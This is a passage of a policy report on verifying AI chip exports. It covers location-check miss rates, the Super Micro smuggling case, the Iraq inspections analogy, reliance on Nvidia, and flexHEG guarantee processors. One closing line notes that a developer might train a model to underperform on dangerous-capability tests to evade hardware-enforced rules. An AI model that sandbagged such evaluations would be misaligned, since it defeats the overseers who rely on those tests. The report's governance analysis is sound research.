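Some supporters of location checks cite increased exports as a benefit. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that BIS must currently choose between imposing broad restrictions, which hinders smuggling but pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which allows more smuggling. With location checks, the briefing argues, American companies could export more while BIS concentrated its limited resources on smugglers.

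That may be right, but the argument depends on the checks' miss rate, which the briefing doesn't give. If the government doubled exports because of location checks, the checks would have to catch more than half of all diversion to reduce smuggling below what it would have been without them. They would have to catch more than two-thirds if exports tripled, and more than nine-tenths if exports increased tenfold.

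The published tests can't show whether location checks meet these requirements. In the experiment with a rented cloud machine, network timings failed to rule out two of 11 false locations. A miss rate of 18 per cent would allow exports to grow more than fivefold. But even if the 11 attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent, so the safe limit on export growth could be anything from less than double to more than fortyfold.

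Location checks also can't detect remote rental, which by ChinaTalk's median estimates gives Chinese companies more than twice as much computing power as smuggling does. If the checks missed 20 per cent of smuggling and all of the rental, they would miss about 76 per cent of the two combined. If smuggling and rental both grew in line with exports, exports could grow by only about a third before Chinese companies gained more computing power than they had without the checks. The November rule on remote access should slow the growth in rentals, if BIS can enforce it.

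The Chip Security Act might not produce a timing-based check, because it would also accept facility inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it would accept company attestations too. These methods probably have very different miss rates. A government that relaxed its licensing because it expected timing-based checks could find that some exporters had supplied only written assurances.

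For now, the United States is adding checks while tightening access to several important markets, including Malaysia and Singapore. As long as exports to those countries don't grow, even a very poor check can't backfire in the way the rule describes. It could backfire if officials later reopened those markets because tracking was in place.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, the Department of Justice charged three men in the Super Micro case: Wally Liaw, the server maker's co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor. The department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as though for its own use, then had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. It also alleges that the defendants staged thousands of non-working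 replicas for the manufacturer's compliance team, and that some of the same replicas appeared again when the Commerce Department came to inspect.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that the compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports a further allegation that Sun took photos and videos of the staged servers for one auditor, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense.

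If the allegations are true, the audits detected little, and passing them helped keep the servers moving. Whether the audits did more harm than good depends on what the manufacturer would have done without them. If it would have shipped the servers anyway, the audits wasted effort but didn't increase diversion. If its doubts would have kept the holds in place, the audits led it to release servers it would otherwise have held.

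The case is weaker evidence that government inspectors were fooled. The indictment alleges that Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. But the Department of Justice describes the staging only as an attempt to pass that inspection, and prosecutors filed the indictment about three months later.

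Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. It also says that Megaspeed, the other company that dominates the public evidence on smuggling, was never its customer (The Straits Times, *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*).

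Taiwanese prosecutors describe a similar failure in a separate case, reported in 聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. They charged eight people in August 2026 over the resale of Super Micro servers to mainland China. Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to check a data centre in September 2025. Prosecutors say the buyer presented a price quotation as a lease, and that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew this and concealed that the rented space couldn't support the 130 servers on order. The scheme unravelled when customs officials demanded an export licence for the last 56 servers and a suspect applied with false information. One defendant, a project manager at the data-centre company, denies the charges and compares the company's role to a landlord's.

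Both cases involve alleged help from insiders, which would make the miss rate much higher than a test against outsiders would suggest. A second clean audit adds little assurance if the same insider or the same replicas can defeat it.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Inspectors can also be accurate about everything they see and still leave governments with the wrong impression. Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and agreed to let the IAEA check the nuclear material it declared. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was there. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not routinely enter. Because the inspectors were verifying only what Iraq had declared, their findings could not establish whether it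 was building a bomb, which was what other governments wanted to know.

The secret programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider access, and that summer they found equipment for separating uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s.

The IAEA first made fuller use of its existing powers. Then, in May 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their inspection agreements. A country that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also ask to visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of secret work.

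Critics of partial controls can point out that it took a war to expose the programme and another six years to agree on stronger rules. Those rules are still voluntary. North Korea never accepted them, and Iran stopped applying them in 2021.

Supporters can reply that the inspections made Iraq's easiest route to a bomb riskier. Iraq already had highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel, but inspectors would have noticed if it had disappeared. Iraq pursued slower and more expensive methods in secret, and began planning to use the declared fuel only after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Gulf War interrupted those plans. The IAEA also had trained inspectors and a legal system on which to build the stronger rules.

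It is harder to judge how much false confidence the clean inspections caused. Foreign companies sold Iraq equipment with possible nuclear uses during the 1980s, but it is unclear how many of those sales their governments would have blocked without the inspections. Israel didn't rely on the inspections, since it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 despite the IAEA's safeguards.

The Iraqi case suggests that officials should measure a chip control's miss rate across all diversion, including chips that never reach a registered site. If a check catches 80 per cent of diversion at registered data centres, but 40 per cent of diversion happens elsewhere, the check misses 52 per cent overall.

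### Confidence in on-chip mechanisms

People may trust a mechanism built into a chip more than an inspector's visit, whether or not the mechanism deserves it. In a 2024 post, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, Lennart Heim argued for tempering enthusiasm about such mechanisms without rejecting them. He advises first deciding what a government needs to be sure of, and against which adversary, and then asking whether the chip is the best place to provide that assurance. Supervising cloud companies may sometimes work better.

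Heim also stresses that the adversary may physically possess the chip and so have time to attack it. This matters for the backfire rule because a hardware mechanism's miss rate can change suddenly. Suppose a location check misses 5 per cent of diverted chips and the government has tripled exports because of it. Diversion is then 15 per cent of its original level. If someone publishes a method that extracts the keys from every chip of that model, the miss rate could approach 100 per cent, and diversion could rise to three times its original level. Officials could stop new sales, but the chips already abroad would stay there. Inspections can also fail, but a single software flaw can affect every site on the same day.

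### Do people take more risk when they feel safer?

Researchers who study risk compensation examine whether people become less careful when a safety measure protects them. Sam Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because more dangerous driving had offset the protection. Kip Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings attributable to child-resistant caps. He suggested that the caps had made parents less careful about where they left medicines.

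Other studies find little or no risk compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that wearing them made drivers more dangerous. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour*, a 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, found that 18 of 23 studies did not support the idea that helmets encourage risky cycling and only two clearly supported it. The evidence on medicine caps also looks better for prescription drugs. Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had cut child deaths from swallowing these drugs by about 45 per cent.

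Safety measures therefore don't automatically make people reckless, and critics of partial controls shouldn't assume that they do. But exporters are in a different position from drivers. A careless driver may be hurt and will often notice a near miss. An exporter profits from a larger order, while most of the harm from diversion falls on others, and officials may never learn about the chips that a check missed. A check can also increase exports without changing anyone's sense of the risk, if its supporters openly promote it as a way to sell more chips.

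### Measuring the miss rate before relaxing the rules

The most direct way to prevent false confidence is to test a check against people who are trying to beat it. Independent testers could use smugglers' methods to try to move a few chips undetected, then compare what they moved with what officials noticed. The test should include the investigation that follows an alert, since an alert alone won't stop a shipment.

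These tests can be small. If officials caught eight independent attempts out of eight, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below a third, which is the limit for tripling exports. For a tenfold increase, the miss rate would have to be below a tenth, and they would need to catch 29 out of 29. Any missed attempt would increase the number of attempts required.

Checks in daily use can perform far worse than their operators expect. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (96 per cent). The screening system handled millions of passengers a week.

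A test could also understate the miss rate, because a hired team may lack a state's money or the inside help alleged in the Super Micro case. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection, and testers who never try impersonation won't find out whether it works. Smugglers can invent new methods after the test, so officials would have to repeat it. Testers or auditors who depend on the seller for future work also have a reason to be lenient.

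Publishing the miss rate would let legislators and outside experts judge whether a proposed expansion was safe. It would also show smugglers how likely they are to be caught, and a high miss rate could weaken a control that deters people mainly because they overestimate it. BIS could publish an overall figure while keeping the test methods secret, or give the results only to the officials and congressional committees that decide on exports. Withholding the figure from the public would protect deterrence better but make it easier for an agency to exaggerate how well its check works.

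A government could also refuse to relax any rule until the check that justifies the change has passed such a test. The delay would hurt honest buyers, and some might turn to Chinese chips. Officials who opposed exports for other reasons could keep demanding more tests. As a compromise, the government could expand exports in stages, with each stage no larger than the evidence supports. If tests showed only that the miss rate was below 50 per cent, it could allow exports to grow by up to half. Even at a 50 per cent miss rate, diversion would then be only 75 per cent of its original level without the check, which leaves some margin in case real smugglers are better than the testers at evading it.

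## When should interim policy rely on existing hardware providers?

The companies that already make and host AI chips could start running checks soonest, while governments test and improve them. Relying on these companies is reasonable if the job is narrow, outsiders can verify the results, and the company would lose more by hiding a violation than by reporting it. Nvidia is the main candidate for export checks. It can probably run basic location checks, but its public statements about smuggling have been unreliable, and it would be very hard to replace.

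### Why governments turn to chip companies

Nvidia designs most data-centre GPUs, so a government that has its cooperation can reach most of the chips that export controls target. The company also holds the keys that remote checks depend on. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that, during manufacture, the company fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell chip, where software can't read it. Nvidia runs a service that compares a chip's signed report with a record of what an unaltered chip should report. An outsider can't do this without Nvidia's help. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that a signature without the manufacturer's certificates proves only that some key signed the message.

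Another reason to rely on Nvidia is its customer records, since BIS has no reliable register of chips abroad, but these records become less complete with each resale. At the December hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about the final users of rented chips. Huang replied that "obviously they're not my customers" and called identifying them a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

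A company can also act faster than a government. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to testimony reported in Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed about 17 months later. A new public system would need staff, legal powers and access to the same keys before it could check anything. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect even an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology.

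This speed may harm honest buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that Nvidia removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers. BIS has to follow published rules when it refuses a licence, whereas a private seller can drop a customer without giving a reason.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Cloud companies can see much about chip use that a chip designer such as Nvidia can't. A designer may have no contact with a chip after selling it, but a cloud company bills its customers regularly, knows how many chips each one uses and can disconnect any customer within minutes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers by securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing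 the rules.

Cloud companies are the natural place to apply the November rule on remote access. But they lose revenue when they turn a customer away, and some may be fronts for smugglers. A government that relied on their own reports would be depending on some suspects to report their own violations.

Private rules can also be much looser than public ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services with customers outside China. A provider with 10,000 H100s could meet that quota while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. The November rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

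In principle, attestation could let a cloud company prove what it is running without revealing customers' data. The hardware would sign a record of the software inside a protected virtual machine, and an auditor would compare it with an approved version. But Gloria Z notes that the operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware without declaring it. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a hidden 1 per cent of the capacity could perform almost 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days. That is roughly the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. An auditor would therefore need to account for all the computing on the site, including any undeclared jobs.

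### Five conditions for relying on a provider

A government can break the question of trust into five conditions and test each one.

| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The provider can do the job | Independent testers try to move chips without the provider noticing |
| It gains from doing the job | Compare the profit on a suspicious sale with the expected cost of making it |
| Others can check its work | Give outsiders the raw evidence and see whether they reach the same result |
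| It answers to a government able to punish it | Look for adequate penalties and for cases in which officials used them |
| A government can replace it | Estimate how long checks would stop if the provider withdrew or lost the government's trust |

A weakness in one condition makes the others more important. For instance, if a company profits from failing to catch violations, outside checks and penalties matter more. But close oversight won't make a company useful if it can't do the job.

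### Can Nvidia do the job?

Nvidia's main tool for this purpose is Fleet Intelligence. A data-centre operator installs a small program on its servers. The program reads data from the chips, such as how heavily they are used, and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Converge Digest reports that the service is free and that Nvidia published the program's source code, so operators can see what data it sends. The service also estimates each chip's location from signal delays.

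The tool supports Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool includes attestation only for the newer two. Earlier demonstrations showed that H100s can sign a timed reply, but Fleet Intelligence apparently doesn't use this capability. This is a serious gap, because an operator controls the server on which the agent runs and could alter the agent to send false data. A missing or false signature would reveal the tampering on a Blackwell chip, but the service has no equivalent protection for an H100.

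Nvidia described the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of chips. It didn't introduce the tool to catch smugglers, though it confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. It didn't say whether the software would help against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* identifies the opt-in design as the drawback, since a smuggler could decline to install the software. The service became generally available in May 2026.

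Later that year, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips. Other customers could still refuse the software, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from everyone who used it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider programme to strengthen oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that every neocloud outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which will let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

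The announcement left out most of the details that would determine whether the requirement works. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't say when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* likewise found no enforcement procedure or penalty. It is also unclear whether Nvidia will monitor locations continuously or customers will produce the evidence only during an audit. If audits were a year apart, a chip could be missing for months before anyone noticed.

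Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips but hasn't said how many the new requirement should cover. The earlier estimate put the stock outside the United States and China at 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If the covered chips were all part of that stock, they would make up about 3 per cent of it if they were H100s, or about 7 per cent if they were B200s. Some are probably in the United States, which would lower both figures, but the share among foreign neoclouds could be higher because those companies own only part of the stock. These figures don't show how well the tool detects diversion, since the first companies to install it may be those with the least to hide.

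The requirement also leaves out other buyers, such as universities, and it won't catch a server that a reseller diverts before a neocloud installs it. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the technology at all.

Investigating a suspicious customer takes different skills from writing monitoring software, and lawmakers doubt that Nvidia has them. After Teter gave evidence behind closed doors, Representative Brian Mast said the company's controls had probably been "like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia is now hiring a chief compliance officer and setting up a national security team, which may help, but it is too early to judge.

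### What the industry said was feasible

Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose March 2026 letter questioned whether chip tracking was feasible. Representative Foster says Nvidia privately assured him that it was, but according to Infobae, he admitted that the company's representatives never put that assurance in writing. He also said he hadn't asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

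Foster's account is uncorroborated, but the dates support his general point. Three months before the association's letter, Nvidia had announced a tool that could identify which country a chip was in. The association could still reasonably object that a legal duty covering every exported chip is much harder to meet than an optional service for newer ones, and it represents companies that may not have Nvidia's technology. But Congress could learn little from its public objection about what its largest members could already do.

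According to Eastland, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence after the December hearing as a "new piece of technology", although it was almost a year old. A government can rely on a company to run a check, but officials should commission their own trials to find out which checks are possible. A company that would have to pay for a requirement has a reason to exaggerate its difficulty.

### Does Nvidia gain from catching smugglers?

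A seller usually makes the same profit on a chip that ends up in China as on one that doesn't. Suppose a company would earn $10 million from an order and sees a 20 per cent chance that the buyer will divert it. It expects officials to discover a quarter of diversions and to prove the seller at fault in half of those. The chance of a penalty is 2.5 per cent. If the company considers only money, it should accept the order unless the penalty would exceed $400 million.

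Refusing a doubtful customer costs a chip company much less when chips are scarce. If another customer would take the same chips within a few weeks, the company might lose only $500,000 by refusing, and a $20 million penalty would then be enough to deter the sale. Nvidia has been in roughly this position, with buyers elsewhere wanting more chips than it can make. Its incentive to turn away doubtful customers will weaken if supply catches up with demand.

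Nvidia may also benefit somewhat from not investigating resold chips, because its legal liability depends on what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. Huang told the Senate that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. A company that investigated little could honestly say the same. Fleet Intelligence could change this by giving Nvidia warnings that are risky to ignore, but only if Nvidia has to look at the data. Legally requiring it to review the chips' locations and report missing chips would remove the advantage of not looking.

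Nvidia also has a political interest in how much smuggling people think there is, because evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter rules. In 2025 it led successful lobbying against the Gain AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Less than two months later, Huang told the Senate that he regretfully believed smuggling was happening.

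Nvidia had strong reasons to change its position by then. Congress was close to passing new restrictions, and Nvidia risked losing access to more markets if it appeared to tolerate smuggling. That pressure may keep Nvidia cooperating, but policymakers should not assume it will last after the hearings end.

### The Megaspeed count

The Megaspeed dispute shows that a provider's check can sound conclusive without settling the question. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS linked the Singapore-based company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, and that American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating the company for more than a year. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export law.

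Huang said he learned about government investigations of Megaspeed sometime in 2024. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He later defended Nvidia's dealings with the company, saying, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one."

That statement could be true even if a large number of chips were diverted. Nvidia's staff could count every chip at the sites Megaspeed showed them, but not chips that never arrived there. Those chips could account for the gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count, a gap equivalent to about 111,000 H100s on Epoch AI's figures. To find out, an investigator would have to match serial numbers from the server makers' shipping records against the chips on site.

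Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a November 2026 Bloomberg report that Blackwell hardware was in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to an unnamed Malaysian customer. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's accusation that Jensen Huang lied about having counted every chip. The Shanghai servers would contradict his claim if they came from Megaspeed's stock, but Gigabyte's statement doesn't establish that they did.

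Jensen Huang said in a written statement submitted on 3 December (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that recent reports had raised additional questions. He told senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from the press. If Nvidia didn't know about all the affiliates, it couldn't have been sure it had found all the sites.

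Huang also has a reported conflict of interest because he had an undisclosed personal relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. He denies giving her confidential information and says he learned only later that Teter had stopped sales to the company. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

A government relying on a provider shouldn't have to resolve disputes like this by deciding whether the provider's chief executive is honest. If BIS had held the shipping records and a list of the serial numbers Nvidia saw, it could have compared them itself. Nvidia's new reporting lines only partly address the problem. The chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, and on 17 November the board set up a committee to oversee export controls. But Reuters, cited by Infobae, noted that all three senior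 security and compliance executives will report to Huang, which could concentrate too much power in one person.

### Oversight, penalties and replacement

Outsiders could check much of Nvidia's work if they had the right evidence. For a location check, they would need the original challenge, the chip's signed response, the time each message was sent or received, and the server's address. BIS could then verify the signature with Nvidia's public key and recalculate the distance. A summary stating that a chip is in Malaysia would be much less useful, because officials would have to trust both Nvidia's measurement and its report of the result.

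This wouldn't protect BIS from a dishonest key holder. Gloria Z warns that anyone who can certify keys could produce valid reports without having the chips. For American export controls, the risk is probably tolerable, because Nvidia would have to commit a fraud that many employees might discover and physical visits could expose. Still, a government should not use Nvidia's signatures as its only evidence that Nvidia's customers obey the rules.

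Nvidia is based in the United States, so the government has ample legal power over it. BIS can fine exporters and refuse licences, Congress can summon executives, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. It is less certain that officials would use these powers against a company so important to the economy. Warren alleges that the Commerce Department approved Nvidia's exports and reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. Infobae relays a New York Times report that the Megaspeed case moved from Commerce to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials, though that sequence doesn't show that the contact caused the transfer.

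Senior members of the administration have also supported Huang personally. He testified that President Trump called him twice during his 11-day absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The White House says it has consistently opposed sending America's most advanced chips to Chinese shell companies. The government may be willing to punish Nvidia, but no proven case has yet tested this.

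Nvidia's greatest weakness as a provider is that it would be hard to replace. If BIS lost confidence in the company, it couldn't hire another firm to make Nvidia's chips sign messages, because Nvidia controls the keys and firmware. Halting Nvidia's exports would punish the company but also cut off most of the world's supply of AI chips, and it wouldn't help locate chips already abroad. BIS could more easily replace Nvidia in running the check, and each of the three main alternatives would take over a different part of that work.

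### Auditors, government servers and open-source firmware

| Alternative | What it takes out of the provider's hands | What it still needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited private auditors | Site visits and the judgement of whether records match | Shipping records and serial numbers |
| Government-run location servers | Timing, records of replies and decisions about alerts | Genuine keys and firmware that answers |
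| Open-source firmware | Private control over how the low-level software works | Proof that the chip runs the published version |

Private audit firms could add inspectors faster than BIS could hire them. A regulator would set standards, accredit firms that met them and withdraw accreditation from those that failed. The system would be weak if exporters chose and paid their own auditors, as the allegation of a "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case suggests. Exporters could instead pay a fee into a common fund, and BIS could assign auditors at random.

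Random assignment helps even if some auditors are corrupt. If one in ten would take a bribe, a smuggler who chooses the auditor can pick a corrupt one every time. With random assignment, the smuggler has a 10 per cent chance of getting a corrupt auditor for one inspection, and a 1 per cent chance of getting corrupt auditors for two independent inspections. Random assignment doesn't help if every honest auditor uses the same incomplete chip list. Auditors therefore need shipping records directly from the manufacturers, and BIS should sometimes repeat their inspections.

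If the government ran the servers, Nvidia would have no part in taking the measurements. BIS would send each query, time the chip's reply and keep the record. Nvidia couldn't hide an embarrassing result, because BIS would see it first. BIS could afford such a network, and Nvidia would only have to supply certified public keys and firmware that responds promptly.

Foreign customers may object more to sending signals to an American government server than to a supplier. Allied governments could run some of the servers themselves and share only failed checks. This might also suit countries that want better information for their own enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. But if more governments run servers, smugglers will have more people they could try to bribe, so several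 servers should time each chip independently.

Open-source firmware would let outside experts look for flaws or hidden functions in the software closest to the chip. Nvidia has opened the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, but the agent runs on the server and depends on lower-level software. Gloria Z explains that even with published code, an auditor needs to confirm that the program on the machine came from that source. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone can turn the same source into an identical program.

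Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already produce open designs for security hardware, though Aarne and Petrie say such efforts typically have limited resources. The designs would take longer to adopt than new servers or auditors. People also can't tell from open code whether someone copied the secret keys at the factory.

For near-term export controls, BIS-run location servers and randomly assigned auditors look like the best combination. The servers could check most connected chips, and auditors could investigate those that failed the check or stopped responding. Nvidia would still need to supply the keys but would no longer judge its own customers.

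### Would China accept Nvidia as a verifier?

A provider that Washington trusts to enforce its export rules may be useless for verifying an agreement with Beijing. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this. In August 2025 it also said that its chips have no "kill switches" for remote disabling without the user's consent and shouldn't be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

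A location check doesn't need a kill switch or access to a customer's files, and security specialists cited by TRT World say engineers can build such a check without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. China still has reason to be suspicious, because it can't easily inspect the whole design and Nvidia must obey American law. Washington's power to punish Nvidia makes the company more acceptable to the US government, but it also makes China less willing to accept it.

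Besides spying, China would have to worry about false reports. Under a treaty limiting how both countries used their chips, Chinese inspectors would need to verify American data centres, many of which use Nvidia hardware. If the US government could obtain Nvidia's certifying keys, it could forge clean reports for chips that were being used to break the treaty. American inspectors would have the same worry about reports from Huawei's chips. Gloria Z concludes that relying exclusively on hardware companies from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

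Each side might also suspect a weakness that experts couldn't find. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They discuss a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and verify or limit its use. Rival blocs could each make one, and the chip would lock if the two processors produced different results. A country could then trust the result without trusting the other side's processor, as long as it trusted the enclosure around both. In their illustrative figures, adding the second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

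Another proposal is for each bloc to build the tamper-resistant enclosure for the chips that the other bloc uses. The builder would then want the enclosure to be hard to defeat. This wouldn't work for the security processor, because the builder could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

Countries would also have to check that factories followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest random testing of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every 1,000 devices and an attacker had altered 1,000, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of the altered devices, and would then have to recognise the alteration. If the attacker had altered only 100, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, so factories would need other safeguards as well.

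All this could take years to negotiate and build. Until then, a treaty that had to start with existing chips would depend more on physical inspections and other evidence that neither country's companies control. Each side could still use its own suppliers' tools to manage its domestic data centres, but the other side would have little reason to believe the results.

### How long should the reliance last?

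For export controls, the United States can defend relying on Nvidia to help determine which country a chip is in. It would be much harder to defend relying on Nvidia to judge how much smuggling takes place, which customers deserve more chips or whether to relax the rules, because the company has a financial interest in all three judgements. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

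The arrangement should give BIS the raw replies and shipping records from the start. The law should require Nvidia to report unresponsive chips and refused inspections within a fixed time, with penalties large enough to outweigh the profit on a suspicious order. Independent testers should try to defeat the system before officials cite its results as a reason to approve more exports. The requirement should also cover other buyers abroad, because smugglers would have an obvious reason to use another kind of company if it covered only neoclouds.

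BIS could probably replace Nvidia's servers with its own in about a year if the firmware update is as simple as IAPS expects, so a deadline of 12 to 18 months for ending Nvidia's sole control of the measurements would be tight but realistic. Reliance on Nvidia's keys will last much longer. Rental contracts in Southeast Asia are long enough that chips with today's keys may stay in service into the early 2030s.

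Officials should review the arrangement sooner if the chip shortage ends, because Nvidia would then lose more money by refusing a doubtful customer. If BIS misses its deadline, or if Nvidia withholds the evidence, the government could keep using Fleet Intelligence to give investigators leads, but it should stop treating a clean report as grounds for a larger export licence.

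## What would stronger controls be, and how soon could they cover most chips?

Location checks can show which country a chip is in, but they can't show what it is computing or disable it if it has been smuggled. Researchers have proposed hardware that could do both, but most of it is still at the design stage. If chip companies began serious work in 2027, chips with such hardware could probably supply most of the world's AI computing power by the early 2030s, though millions of older chips without it would still exist.

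### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip and its memory inside an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can record or block what the chip does.

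Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They sign a firmware update containing the rule, and each guarantee processor installs it only if the signatures are valid. During a training run, the guarantee processors count the operations on their own chips and exchange encrypted, signed messages to add up the total for the cluster. When the run ends, they sign a statement that it stayed under the limit. An inspector can check the statement without seeing the model, the training data or the exact count. If the governments want to enforce the rule as well as verify it, the guarantee processors can stop the chips at the limit.

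The enclosure protects the system from the chip's owner. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign statements. The enclosure can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This response runs on separate circuitry so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A flexHEG device could enforce many rules that a location check can't. It could keep a model encrypted except on approved machines, require several governments to approve a large training run, or halt training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Rules based on such tests are less reliable because a developer might train the model to do badly on them. Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem.

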